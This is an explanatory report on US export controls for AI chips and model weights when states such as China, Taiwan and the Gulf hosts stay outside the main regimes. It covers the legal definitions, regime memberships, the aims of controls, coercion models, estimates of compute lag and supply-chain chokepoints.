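# Export controls on AI chips and model weights when major states stay outside

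## What is controlled, and which states stay outside

Export controls are laws that require sellers to get government permission before certain goods, software or technical knowledge go abroad or reach particular foreign users. Most industrial states apply them to weapons and to dual-use items, which have both civilian and military uses, such as machine tools, sensors, aircraft parts and fast computers. Since October 2022 the United States has also applied them to AI chips, which are processors, such as Nvidia's H100, built to train or run large AI models. In January 2025 it added a control on model weights, the learned numbers that make a trained model work, but never enforced it.

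The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, is in charge of the controls. In a notice revising its 2023 rules, BIS said the purpose was to limit China's ability to buy advanced computing chips and to make chips "critical for military advantage". *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026), an account of the newest rule by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes a wider aim of keeping Chinese companies short of the computing power (compute) they need for frontier AI models, including civilian ones.

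Both aims depend on other countries. The United States designs most AI chips but manufactures few of them, and the finished servers pass through or end up in dozens of states. Some of those states cooperate, while others have never joined, can veto common rules, or are themselves the target. The controls are therefore a partial regime, meaning a set of export controls that one or more major states do not join. A state that takes no part in a given set is an outside state for that set.

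### Why chips, and why weights

A company trains a large model by running thousands of AI chips for weeks or months, which produces a file of weights. To use the model, it loads that file onto AI chips. Training data and methods matter too, but much of the data comes from the open internet, and methods spread through papers and people changing jobs. Chips and weights are the two ingredients a government can at least describe in a regulation and then look for.

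Chips are much easier to control than model weights. They are physical objects that customs officers can inspect, and each leading chip costs tens of thousands of dollars. Few firms make them. Nvidia designs most of the AI chips sold outside China, and TSMC in Taiwan manufactures most of the advanced ones. TSMC relies on ASML in the Netherlands, the only commercial supplier of the most advanced lithography machines, which print circuit patterns onto silicon. A government with influence over these few companies can therefore affect supply worldwide.

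That influence weakens after the first sale. A server can change hands several times, and diversion, the transfer of a controlled item to an unlicensed user or place, may happen long after the manufacturer has lost track of the server. Users also do not need to own chips if they have remote access, which means using chips in someone else's data centre over a network. BIS (2026) justified its November rule by arguing that cloud computing had made remote access steadily easier, including from data centres in countries outside the US restrictions.

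Weights pose a different problem because they are only a file. A trillion-parameter model stored at one byte per parameter takes up one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. Copying it costs almost nothing and leaves the original in place, so the owner may not notice, and nobody can recall a copy once it is abroad. If the developer publishes the weights for anyone to download, as makers of open-weight models do, there is no seller to license. A control on weights can realistically cover only models that developers keep private, and its effectiveness depends heavily on how well those developers secure their computers.

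Chip controls put some limit on how useful stolen or published weights are, because the holder still needs chips to run them. A few servers are enough for a small group of users, but serving millions of people or training a successor model takes thousands of chips. Chip controls therefore do little to limit a holder who needs only a little compute.

### The basic vocabulary

The American definitions matter even to companies that have never traded with the United States, because US export law follows certain goods around the world. BIS's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations* sets them out. The Export Administration Regulations (EAR) are the US rules for civilian and dual-use items, and the main terms are these:

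- A licence is the government's permission for a transaction. The agency can grant it, refuse it or attach conditions.
- An export is a shipment or transmission of an item out of the United States, in any manner. Sending a file counts.
- A re-export is the shipment or transmission of an item from one foreign country to another, when the item is subject to the EAR.
- An in-country transfer is a change of end use or end user within the same foreign country. The item need not move.
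- A deemed export is the release of controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States. The law treats it as an export to the country where that person most recently took citizenship or permanent residency.

"Release" has a broad meaning. SLAC's *Deemed Export*, a guide from the physics laboratory at Stanford, lists reading specifications or plans, conversation, and hands-on training with controlled equipment. But under the EAR, sending unclassified technology or software across a border is not an export if it has end-to-end encryption that meets a set standard and the sender does not deliberately store it in a country under a US arms embargo. Controls on intangible items therefore usually apply when someone gains the ability to read them, whatever route the data takes.

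The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has jurisdiction over any item subject to the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), but not every such item needs a licence. The EAR cover everything located in the United States, US-origin items anywhere, foreign goods with more than a set share of controlled US content, and certain goods made abroad with US technology or equipment. The foreign direct product rule covers the last group, and is how US law can apply to a chip made in Taiwan.

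Two kinds of control can make a licence necessary. A control list identifies items by their technical properties and states which destinations require a licence. The US list covers advanced AI chips under entry 3A090 and the computers that contain them under 4A090. An end-use control applies because of what the item will do or who will use it, even if the destination alone would not require a licence.

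Suppose a contract manufacturer in Taiwan builds a server with eight controlled AI chips and sells it to a data-centre company in Malaysia. Taiwan's authorities treat the sale as an export, while BIS treats it as a re-export, even though the server has never been in the United States. Until November 2026, a sale like this would ordinarily have needed no US licence if the buyer had no Chinese parent. It now needs one unless the buyer or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in the United States.

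A year later the Malaysian company sells the server to another firm in Malaysia, whose parent company is in Shenzhen. This is an in-country transfer, because the end user changes but the server stays in Malaysia, and it needs a licence because the buyer's parent is in China. The new owner then ships the server to Shenzhen, which is a second re-export and, without a licence, clearly diversion. If the Taiwanese seller had intended the server for Shenzhen from the start, the first leg would already have been a re-export to China, because only the final destination counts under the EAR.

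The older definitions fit badly if the server stays in Malaysia and engineers in Shenzhen log in to it. No hardware moves, and the rules on deemed exports cover technology and source code, which a customer renting computing time does not necessarily receive. BIS maintains that its earlier rules already covered some such arrangements, a claim that Morrison Foerster calls contestable. The November rule addresses the gap by requiring a licence for chips that the supplier knows will go to a data centre providing large amounts of compute to Chinese companies.

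### What each state does in the chip trade

Five places matter most as suppliers. The United States designs the chips and writes the export rules that reach furthest. Taiwan manufactures the chips, the Netherlands and Japan make machines needed to produce advanced ones, and South Korea makes much of the high-bandwidth memory that sits beside the processor. All five license sensitive exports under their own laws, but they do not necessarily want the same thing. A Korean or Taiwanese firm that refuses a Chinese order may be following its own government's policy or only complying with the US foreign direct product rule.

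China is the main target and also a rival supplier, since Huawei and other Chinese companies design their own AI chips and are willing to sell them to buyers the United States turns away. The restricted group in law consists of Macau and the countries under a US arms embargo, and Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) lists Iran, North Korea, Belarus and Cuba among them. Only China has a large AI industry, and it shapes nearly every choice in the rules.

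Russia matters here more for its seat in the Wassenaar Arrangement than for its small chip industry. The Arrangement is a group of 42 states that agree on lists of arms and dual-use goods to control, including categories for electronics and computers. According to the Wassenaar Arrangement's *About Us* page, the members take all plenary decisions by consensus, so Russia alone can block any new entry. They also keep their deliberations confidential, which makes it hard for outsiders to establish who objected to what. Even without Russia, a proposal aimed openly at China would fit poorly with the Arrangement's description of itself as "not directed against any state or group of states". Members can still refuse individual exports under national law, which is how the chip controls work in practice.

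Chips pass through Malaysia, Singapore and the Gulf states or run in data centres there. BIS considers the risk of diversion higher than normal in Malaysia and Singapore, according to Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026). CBS News' *After Nvidia scandal, Commerce Department moves to curb remote access* reported particular concern that Chinese users rent chips in South-East Asian data centres. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) describes a licence requirement for the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for transactions that involve only pre-approved entities.

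These governments' cooperation matters a good deal to the United States. BIS officials may check a foreign buyer before issuing a licence or inspect a server after delivery, but under the EAR they must act consistently with the host country's laws as far as possible. An unwilling or slow host government can make these checks much less useful.

India and Brazil are large buyers that want their own AI industries and do not want to serve another country's policy. India has still moved towards the existing export control regimes. WorldECR's *India joins the Australia Group* (2018) records that India joined three of the four main regimes between June 2016 and January 2018 but failed to get the consensus needed to join the fourth, the Nuclear Suppliers Group. Brazil belongs to the missile and nuclear regimes but was still on the November 2026 list of countries that need a US licence for advanced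 chips.

These roles overlap. Singapore and the Gulf states buy chips for their own projects and also host other people's, and Brazil now appears in American rules as a diversion risk.

### Who belongs to which regime

Four international arrangements coordinate export controls. The Wassenaar Arrangement covers conventional arms and dual-use goods; the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR) covers missiles and drones; the Nuclear Suppliers Group covers nuclear exports; and the Australia Group covers materials for chemical and biological weapons. None is based on a treaty. Members make political commitments and carry them out through their own laws.

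The memberships in the table below come from the regimes' own lists, which show 42 states in Wassenaar, 35 in the MTCR and 48 in the Nuclear Suppliers Group's *Participants*. The last column uses the full list that the Australia Group (2018) published when India joined. The chair's statement from the June plenary (Australia Group, 2026) gives the same total of 42 countries and the European Union.

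| State | Main role in the AI chip trade | Wassenaar | MTCR | Nuclear Suppliers Group | Australia Group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | controlling supplier | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Netherlands | controlling supplier | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Japan | controlling supplier | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| South Korea | controlling supplier | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Taiwan | controlling supplier | no | no | no | no |
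| China | target and rival supplier | no | no | yes | no |
| Russia | member able to block common rules | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Malaysia | transit and hosting | no | no | no | no |
| Singapore | transit and hosting | no | no | no | no |
| Saudi Arabia, UAE, Qatar | transit and hosting | no | no | no | no |
| India | buyer with its own ambitions | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Brazil | buyer with its own ambitions | no | yes | yes | no |

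Membership in these regimes matches the chip trade poorly. Taiwan, where most advanced AI chips are made, belongs to none of the four, and neither do the main transit and hosting countries. China belongs only to the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose guidelines concern nuclear exports. Wassenaar's subject matter best suits a chip control, but Russia is a member while China and Taiwan are not.

A country marked "no" in the table may still have export controls. Outsiders can adopt a regime's list without joining, and the Australia Group reports that many do. Albania and Montenegro formally declared in 2025 that they would follow its rules. But outsiders cannot vote on the list or take part in the exchange of information about suspicious buyers.

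### The position in December 2026

US controls on advanced AI chips are in force and wider than they were a year ago. Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026) reports that before November, exporters needed licences to ship to about 40 countries, and to ship anywhere to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China or another restricted country. The rule of 19 November 2026 added Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, as well as the data-centre control. Dechert's *New AI Export Controls* (2026), dated 2 December, notes that the Commerce Department may name more countries. The rule is interim and open to public comment until January 2027, so details may still change. Less advanced chips remain on sale, and President Trump defended selling them on the day the government released the rule. The rule also deleted 4E091, the entry for model weights, so the US list no longer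 has a control specific to weights. China has not agreed to any international regime that covers advanced AI chips.

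## Deciding what a partial regime can achieve

Officials give several reasons for the chip controls and rarely rank them. If every supplier joined, the ranking would hardly matter, because the controls could achieve almost any aim. In a partial regime, the same controls can serve one aim well and fail completely at another, so the designer has to choose the aim before deciding which chips to control or where to set the threshold.

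### Six aims and what each needs

- Complete denial means that the target never gets the item. Every supplier and transit country has to take part, and the target must be unable to make the item itself. One willing seller is enough to defeat it. No partial regime can promise this for AI chips, since China already makes some.
- Delay means that the target gets there later than it otherwise would. Controls can leak and still achieve this. The time gained is worth only what someone does with it, such as repairing vulnerable computer systems or negotiating.
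- A cap on quantity lets the target have some of the item but not a lot. It suits goods whose value depends on how many the owner has, and it requires officials to keep a rough count of what the target buys, rents and makes.
- Higher cost is the easiest aim. Almost any control makes the target pay a smuggler's margin, use worse equipment or build its own factories. A rich state that puts AI first may simply pay.
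- Keeping an item from non-state groups, such as terrorists, needs the widest membership, because such a group can buy from anyone. It does not require the members to be friends.
- Bargaining weight comes from withholding the item, or threatening to, in exchange for something else. The members must control something the target cannot replace, and they must be willing to sell it once they get what they asked for.

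Some of these aims conflict. A government that will never sell has nothing to offer in a bargain, and one that wants China's help in keeping chips from terrorists will have a harder time getting that help while it refuses to sell China the same chips.

According to Holland & Knight, the November 2026 rule requires a licence when a data centre provides Chinese companies with more than 12 million in aggregate total processing performance (TPP), the US measure of chip speed. *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (The Vanguard USA, 2026) cites a TechCrunch estimate that this equals about 750 Nvidia H100s. The limit applies to one data centre or a linked group. If this description is right, a Chinese company could rent just under the limit in each of ten unconnected data centres, although it would be awkward to use chips spread across them for one large training run.

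### How the American aim has moved

Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, announced a change of aim in September 2022, a month before the first AI chip controls. *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan* (2022) describes the earlier policy as a "sliding scale" that required the United States to stay only a couple of generations ahead. Sullivan said it now had to keep "as large of a lead as possible" in advanced logic and memory chips.

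Under a sliding scale, a government can keep allowing sales of older chips, raise the threshold as its own industry advances, and check whether it has the lead it wanted. If the goal is a lead "as large as possible", officials never reach a point where they have met it. Every chip still on sale looks like a gap in the controls, and officials also have to worry about the target's own factories, since domestic production shrinks the lead just as imports do.

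In the same speech, Sullivan also claimed that allied restrictions had forced Russia to use chips from dishwashers in military equipment, and said that controls could be used to "impose costs on adversaries" as well as to prevent sales. He was defending his own government's policy, so the example calls for some caution. Even if his account is accurate, Russia still found substitutes, though inferior ones, so the restrictions did not cut off its supply of chips.

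By January 2026 the United States had partly reversed the policy. BIS stopped presuming that it would refuse licences to sell China chips in the class of Nvidia's H200 and began reviewing applications case by case. Mondaq's *Administration Policies On Advanced AI Chips Codified, With Reverberations Across AI Ecosystem* (2026) reports that sellers must certify that the United States has enough of the product and that production for China will not take factory capacity from American customers. The day after the BIS change, the president imposed a 25% tariff on imports of advanced AI chips not meant for the US supply chain. These measures serve industrial aims, protecting American buyers and raising revenue, and have little to do with how far China trails.

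The November rule on remote access then tightened the controls again.

Whether selling H200s to China is a mistake depends on the aim of the controls. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, a Council on Foreign Relations analysis, estimated that three million H200s sold in 2026 would give China more computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest. Sales on that scale undermine a policy of keeping the largest possible lead. A policy of capping quantity could allow a smaller number, and a bargaining policy might trade the chips for a Chinese concession.

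### Terrorists and small states as a separate aim

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) separate competition with China from nonproliferation, their term for keeping dangerous AI from "rogue actors" (terrorist groups and small pariah states). They expect the threat of sabotage to restrain the superpowers, and propose controls on chips and weights for less predictable actors.

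Hendrycks and colleagues model their proposed chip controls on those for enriched uranium. Sellers would apply for a licence naming the chips, the recipient and any planned transfers. Trusted firms would report each resale, and inspectors would check that the chips were where the records put them. Hendrycks and colleagues think China could come to share the aim of controlling these chips. They note that the United States worked with both the Soviet Union and China on nuclear, biological and chemical arms, and later paid to secure weapons material in the former Soviet Union, because none of these governments wanted such weapons or material to escape control.

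They also set a lower standard for protecting weights. Developers should be able to protect them from well-funded terrorists and disloyal employees, but security that could withstand a superpower would take years to build and would drive away foreign researchers, including the Chinese nationals who make up a double-digit percentage of researchers at most US AI companies.

The separation is useful, though the paper does not apply it consistently. Its example of a violation is a facility in Singapore that reroutes chips to China, which is not a rogue actor by the paper's definition. Hendrycks and colleagues also argue that restricting compute limits rogue actors because the compute used to train a model correlates at over 95% with its benchmark performance. This correlation is a good reason to think a terrorist group cannot train a leading model, but it does little to show that the group cannot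 run a published one on a few servers.

### Foreign availability and the coalition's share

Foreign availability is the extent to which a buyer can get a comparable item from a source that does not control its export. It depends on how good the substitute is, how many units the other source can deliver, and how many the buyer needs. *Geopolitics of AI*, by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, includes an estimate that Huawei will produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026. Foreign availability is therefore low for a Chinese company planning a very large data centre, but close to complete for someone who needs eight chips.

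Controls can also raise foreign availability, because refused buyers will pay for alternatives. *Understanding Geoeconomics in a Volatile World* (Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, 2026) used language models to read earnings calls and analyst reports, and found that Chinese firms responded to US semiconductor controls with more domestic research and development.

The same three economists modeled what a country loses when a dominant state or coalition cuts it off. They measure power by that loss, since a country will not accept a demand that would harm it more than being cut off. They found that power rises very steeply as the coalition's share of supply approaches 100%, so even one small supplier staying out can weaken the coalition considerably.

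Suppose a country imports all its servers from members of one coalition. If they refuse to sell, it can't get any at any price, so they can demand a great deal. Now suppose an outside supplier wins a tenth of the market. If the coalition refuses to sell, the country can switch to that supplier, though it will pay more and might get worse servers. The coalition still has 90% of the market, but it can no longer demand anything the country would find worse than switching.

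Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger (2026), in *A Theory of Economic Coercion and Fragmentation*, give a formula for the effect on import prices. If the coalition controls a share s of the country's imports of an item, withdrawing them multiplies the price index for those imports by

(1 / (1 − s)) ^ (1 / (σ − 1))

where σ, the elasticity of substitution, measures how easily buyers can swap one foreign source for another. The paper uses σ = 6 for goods and 1.78 for financial services, which are hard to replace. Putting those values into the formula gives these multiples:

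| Coalition's share of imports | Price multiple, easily replaced (σ = 6) | Price multiple, hard to replace (σ = 1.78) |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | infinite | infinite |
| 95% | 1.8 | 47 |
| 90% | 1.6 | 19 |
| 80% | 1.4 | 7.9 |
| 50% | 1.1 | 2.4 |

Neither column is an estimate for AI chips. The model also holds prices constant and covers the medium run, when buyers have had time to rearrange their purchases. In effect, the country can buy as much as it wants from the outside supplier at the old price. If that supplier cannot expand production, the country is left with roughly the 100 servers it was already getting from that source. AI chips are nearer to this second case today because Huawei is short of advanced memory. The formula therefore overstates how much a small outside supplier weakens the coalition's position now, and will become more accurate if that supplier becomes able to expand.

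Some evidence suggests that governments use economic pressure where control is nearly complete. *Economic Power in International Trade* (2026) compared episodes of economic coercion with all 3,160 pairs among eighty economies. Very lopsided relationships, those above 0.8 on its index of asymmetry, accounted for 71% of the episodes but only 31% of all pairs. When a coalition applied the pressure, the median score was 0.99. These figures show where coercion takes place but don't measure whether it works. The paper also found that neither the United States nor China concentrates on the targets over which it has the greatest advantage.

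The result means that recruiting the last missing supplier is worth more effort than its market share suggests. It also counts against using leverage too freely. Clayton and colleagues conclude that a dominant power can gain by credibly limiting its demands, because other countries then have less reason to build alternatives. That advice suits a government that wants bargaining power, but it is hard to reconcile with a policy of seeking the largest possible lead, which gives the target a strong reason to build its own supply.

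### How much delay a compute gap buys

The following calculation uses round numbers for illustration and is not a forecast. Suppose an outside state has one eighth of the leader's training compute. This is a reasonable starting point for China, because Epoch AI estimates that since 2022 about 72% of AI compute has ended up in the United States and 10% in China, or roughly seven to one. Tao (2025), in *China's AI compute centers*, quotes other estimates from fivefold to tenfold. These are national totals, and the gap between the largest single training runs may differ.

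If frontier training compute grows 5x a year, the leader had the outside state's present compute ln 8 / ln 5 years ago, or about 1.3 years. (The quotient of the logarithms counts how many yearly fivefold steps make a factor of eight.)

A different calculation gives the time the outside state needs to reach a fixed capability, such as that of the leader's best model today. The state needs eight times its present effective compute, which is compute adjusted for algorithmic efficiency. If its compute grows 2x a year and better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given result by a factor of three each year, its effective compute grows 6x a year. It then reaches that capability in ln 8 / ln 6 years, or about 1.2.

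The two results are close only by coincidence. If the leader's compute grows 5x a year and the outside state's grows 2x, the compute gap reaches 20x after one year and 50x after two, and the lag lengthens to 1.9 and then 2.4 years. The outside state still reaches the fixed capability in about 14 months, whatever the leader does in the meantime. The growing lag is some reassurance to a government that wants to stay ahead, but it gives no extra time to one that fears a particular capability, such as help with designing a pathogen.

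Outside developers may also lag less in model capability than in compute, because today's algorithms let them do more with the same number of chips than the leader once could. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) multiplies yearly gains from hardware (1.5x), investment (2.5x) and algorithms (3x) to get about 10x yearly growth in effective compute. At that pace, an eightfold gap is only 0.9 years of frontier progress.

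The next table changes one assumption at a time in the calculation for a fixed capability.

| Assumption changed | Years to reach the capability |
|---|---|
| None (gap 8x, own compute 2x a year, algorithms 3x a year) | 1.2 |
| Gap of 5x | 0.9 |
| Gap of 16x | 1.5 |
| Own compute grows 1.4x a year | 1.4 |
| Own compute does not grow | 1.9 |
| Algorithms do not improve | 3.0 |
| Algorithms improve 2x a year | 1.5 |
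| Algorithms improve 6x a year | 0.8 |
| Algorithms improve 20x a year | 0.6 |

The rate of algorithmic progress matters most because it has the largest effect on what a partial regime can achieve and because researchers disagree about it most. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a forum post revised in February 2026, gives three estimates of roughly 3x to 4x a year. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a range of 2x to 6x.

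Some estimates are far higher. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* estimates how fast the compute needed to match an existing capability falls, which is the rate that matters to a follower. One way of averaging the data gives 60x a year and another gives 16x; the author expects about 20x. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) compared models directly and got estimates from 2x to 400x, with a median near 10x, but calls the method quite unreliable. At 60x, the delay in the illustration falls to about five months.

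Other work suggests that a state short of chips gains less from algorithmic progress than these averages imply. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) finds that the move to transformers and a better balance between model size and training data could account for most of the progress between 2017 and 2023. Both changes help more at larger scale. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* reports that the largest advances also took a lot of compute to develop and validate. A follower may not need that compute, because it can read about a method after the leader has run the experiments. The dependence on scale is a greater handicap, because even a published method works less well on fewer chips.

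The other growth rates are known more precisely. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, estimates that frontier training compute has grown 5x a year since 2020, with a 90% interval of 4x to 6x. Across that interval, the compute lag falls only from 1.5 to 1.2 years.

Growth in training compute could slow. Part of it has come from longer training runs, which Epoch AI's *Longest training run* projects will reach an economic limit of about nine months around 2027. If runs stopped getting longer, growth would be about 3.6x a year and an eightfold compute gap would equal a lag of 1.6 years. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* notes that leading companies' compute has been growing faster than the world's total, which cannot continue once they hold most of it. If their compute grew only as fast as the compute of newly sold chips, 2.5x a year, the lag would be 2.3 years.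 Spending shows no such slowdown yet. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts yearly growth in compute spending at 4x for Anthropic and 3x for OpenAI.

An estimate of 2x a year may overstate how fast the outside state's computing capacity will grow. Tao cites a projection by the market research firm IDC that China's AI computing capacity will rise from 1,037 exaflops at the end of 2025 to 2,782 by 2028, or about 1.4x a year.

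The delay depends on the logarithm of the compute gap, so doubling the gap adds less than five months under the original assumptions. A government that wants several more years of delay cannot get them by tightening chip controls a little. Algorithms would also have to spread more slowly, and chip controls do not stop published research from spreading. But a state that matches a capability with an eighth of the compute still has only an eighth of the compute to run it, so a cap on compute can keep limiting how much the state uses that capability after the delay has ended.

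### Limited goods and copyable goods

Chips are a limited good, so if a coalition withholds 100,000 chips and a tenth leak, the target is still 90,000 short. Each smuggled chip can do only one job at a time, and the target must smuggle again to get next year's supply.

Export controls can still impose some restraint when many chips are smuggled. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, roughly a third of the country's compute. If an outside state had an eighth of the leader's compute and had smuggled a third of it, the leader's advantage would have been twelvefold without smuggling, instead of eightfold. On the assumptions used above, the smuggled chips shorten the state's wait for a fixed capability by less than three months. They undermine a limit on the quantity of compute more, because they raise the state's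 total by half.

A leak of one tenth has a quite different effect with weights than with chips, because weights can be copied. If ten developers hold models of similar ability and nine guard them perfectly, the tenth can still give everyone the full capability by publishing its weights. Hendrycks and colleagues call such weights "irreversibly proliferated".

The restraint therefore depends on the weakest holder. In another made-up example, if each of the ten holders has an independent 5% chance of losing its weights in a given year, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40%. Adding careful members to the regime does not lower that chance, and each new holder raises it.

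A control on weights can still delay the first release. The length of the delay depends partly on developers who publish their own models. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* estimated in October 2026 that the best open-weight model trailed closed models in cyber capabilities by six to seven months. Unless the regime also restrains the publishers of open-weight models, even perfect security at every closed developer would keep such cyber capabilities out of general circulation for only about half a year.

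## Choosing which link of the chip supply chain to control

An AI chip passes through companies in several states before anyone trains a model on it. A coalition that wants to limit an outside state's compute can refuse to sell it finished chips, or refuse to supply the machines, memory or factory time needed to make them. The choice determines which governments have to cooperate and how soon the outside state runs short of compute.

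### From design software to servers

Three firms supply most of the software that engineers use to lay out chips. Software is hard to withhold because a customer can keep using an old or pirated copy. BIS has tried to address this by controlling some software keys, which unlock such programs.

A factory, or fab, then builds the circuits on silicon wafers in many layers. It needs lithography machines to print the patterns and other machines to deposit material, etch it away and inspect the result. ASML's most advanced lithography machines print with extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light. ASML and Nikon of Japan sell the next best kind, immersion machines, which pass deep ultraviolet (DUV) light through a film of water. A fab without EUV can print fine features by exposing the same layer several times, but this takes longer and ruins more chips.

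The fab cuts each wafer into dies, the bare pieces of silicon that carry the circuits. A packaging company mounts one or more dies beside stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which supplies data fast enough to keep the processor from sitting idle. Another company builds the packaged chips into servers.

The judgements in the table's last column are rough because China has not yet replaced most of these suppliers. The entry for memory draws on Epoch AI, which expects China's memory shortage to ease as its production grows through 2030.

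| Link | Main suppliers outside China | Where they are | Time China would need to replace them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design software | 3 (Synopsys, Cadence, Siemens EDA) | United States, with one German owner | A few years; old copies still work |
| EUV lithography | 1 (ASML) | Netherlands | Probably five years or more |
| Immersion DUV lithography | 2 (ASML, Nikon) | Netherlands, Japan | Several years for reliable machines in quantity |
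| Etching, deposition and inspection | About 6, including Applied Materials, Lam Research, KLA and Tokyo Electron | Mostly United States and Japan | One to five years, depending on the tool |
| Advanced fabrication | 3 (TSMC, Samsung, Intel) | Taiwan, South Korea, United States | Already possible at an older level; the newest level depends on lithography |
| High-bandwidth memory | 3 (SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron) | South Korea, United States | Until about 2030 for large quantities |
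| Advanced packaging | About 5 | Taiwan, United States, South Korea | One to three years |
| Servers | Dozens | Many states | None; Chinese firms already build them |

### Finding the link that limits output

A company with processor dies for ten chips and memory for four can finish only four. An outside state's output is therefore the smallest number of chips that any one link can support:

output = min(dies, memory, packaging, ...), with each link counted in finished chips

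At each link, the target state's supply is what it makes, buys from suppliers outside the coalition, smuggles, and has in stock. A refusal to sell reduces output only if it pushes supply at that link below supply at every other link. The coalition should therefore look for a link, such as EUV lithography, that has few outside suppliers and where the target would be slow to build its own supply. Servers are a poor choice because many outside suppliers sell them and the target could quickly build its own.

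Suppose an outside state has enough dies for a million chips a year but enough memory for only 300,000. Halving its supply of dies would leave output at 300,000, while halving its memory would cut output to 150,000. But if the coalition halves only the dies and the state then triples its memory supply, the dies will limit output to 500,000 chips instead of 900,000. A control that has no effect today can therefore matter later, which is a reason to keep controls on chipmaking tools even while memory is scarcer.

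How soon a ban takes effect also depends on the link. Lithography machines last for years, so a ban on new ones stops a fab from expanding but doesn't reduce its current output. Every new AI chip needs memory, so a ban on memory takes effect as soon as the stockpile runs out. A ban on finished chips takes effect soonest, but officials have to watch thousands of buyers instead of a few dozen fabs.

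### How the other suppliers joined

The first important case predates the AI chip controls. *Strip the MATCH Act From the Defense Bill*, an opinion piece by Amuse on X, describes an EUV machine that was bound for China during President Trump's first term and had too little American content for Washington to block it. Secretary of State Mike Pompeo raised the matter with the Dutch prime minister, American officials shared an intelligence assessment, and the Dutch export licence lapsed. The story suits the author's argument that presidents should keep a free hand in such talks. In any case, Stanciuc (2026) notes in *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable* that ASML has never shipped an EUV machine to China.

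In October 2022 the United States restricted its own toolmakers and the help Americans could give to advanced Chinese fabs. Dutch and Japanese firms could still sell competing machines. The following year the Netherlands began to require licences for some immersion machines, and Japan did the same for 23 kinds of chipmaking equipment.

US legal reach and allied consent worked together to control exports of chipmaking equipment. According to Amuse on X, the United States itself licensed exports of two older ASML immersion lithography models until the Dutch government took over the licensing in September 2024. The Dutch regained control of these exports by adopting a restriction that the United States already applied.

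South Korea's memory makers came under the controls mainly through US law. The December 2024 controls used the foreign direct product rule to cover HBM made abroad with American technology, so they applied to Samsung and SK Hynix whether or not the Korean government agreed. Both companies also run large memory factories in China and need American permission to keep them equipped. However, they had sales to lose, and Chinese buyers prepared for the cut-off by stockpiling. Design & Reuse's *China's AI Chip Ambitions Limited by HBM Memory Supply, Notes Report* cites an estimate by the chip research firm SemiAnalysis that Chinese firms had accumulated about 11.4 million HBM stacks from Samsung.

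Taiwan has the most direct security interest, since China claims the island and Taiwan's economy depends on TSMC. TSMC also relies on American tools and sells mainly to American designers, so breaching US rules would be extremely costly for the company. In June 2025 Taiwan's trade authorities added Huawei and SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, to their own list of companies that Taiwanese exporters need a permit to supply.

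Allies hesitate partly because none wants to act alone. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2026), a Washington think tank, describes a coordination problem in which restrictions work only if all countries act together, but the first to act gives up the Chinese market. China accounted for 29.1% of ASML's sales in 2025 and should account for about 20% in 2026, according to *Netherlands Seeks To Block US Bill Restricting China's Access To Chipmaking Tools* (Zhang, 2026). Governments also had to expect retaliation. In July 2023, days after the Dutch published their measures, China announced export licensing for gallium and germanium, two metals used in chipmaking.

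### Older machines, servicing and parts

Allied controls on chipmaking tools still differ from American ones, and ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* identifies servicing as a major gap. Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA are barred from maintaining tools at advanced Chinese fabs, but ASML and Tokyo Electron are allowed to, even if they can no longer sell the same tool new. Because China already has many immersion lithography machines, a servicing ban could reduce the output of existing fabs, which a sales ban cannot do.

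Controls that name particular companies or factories leave another gap. SemiAnalysis reports that export controls do not cover all the fabs Huawei is building. Senator Pete Ricketts, quoted by Senate Democrats, complains that Beijing uses front companies to get around these "entity-based restrictions". Controls on parts matter too, because a Chinese toolmaker that can buy foreign lenses, lasers or pumps has less to develop itself.

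Senator Pete Ricketts and other members of Congress introduced the MATCH Act in April 2026 to close these gaps. His office's *Ricketts, Kim to Introduce MATCH Act* (2026) describes the targets as "chokepoint" tools that adversaries "cannot build themselves", which is close to the test above. The bill would ban exports of DUV lithography systems to all of China and name five Chinese chip companies in the statute, according to Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip the DoC of chip-export discretion*. The US House of Representatives' *MATCH Act* (2026) also covers components.

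The bill starts with diplomacy. The Senate version gives allies 150 days to adopt equivalent controls, and the administration can add up to 90 more. If the administration then finds that an ally has not adopted them, that talks have been exhausted and that waiting would harm US security, the Commerce Department must apply American controls to the foreign machines. The House version, according to Amuse on X, allows 240 days and bars officials from using a waiver to accept weaker allied rules.

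By early December the bill was close to becoming law. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that the last committee chairman whose consent was needed had agreed to put it in the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for half a century. The Senate bill had told officials to refuse licences for servicing restricted tools at designated Chinese fabs. Negotiators softened this part, so companies would need US permission for that work but would not face an outright ban.

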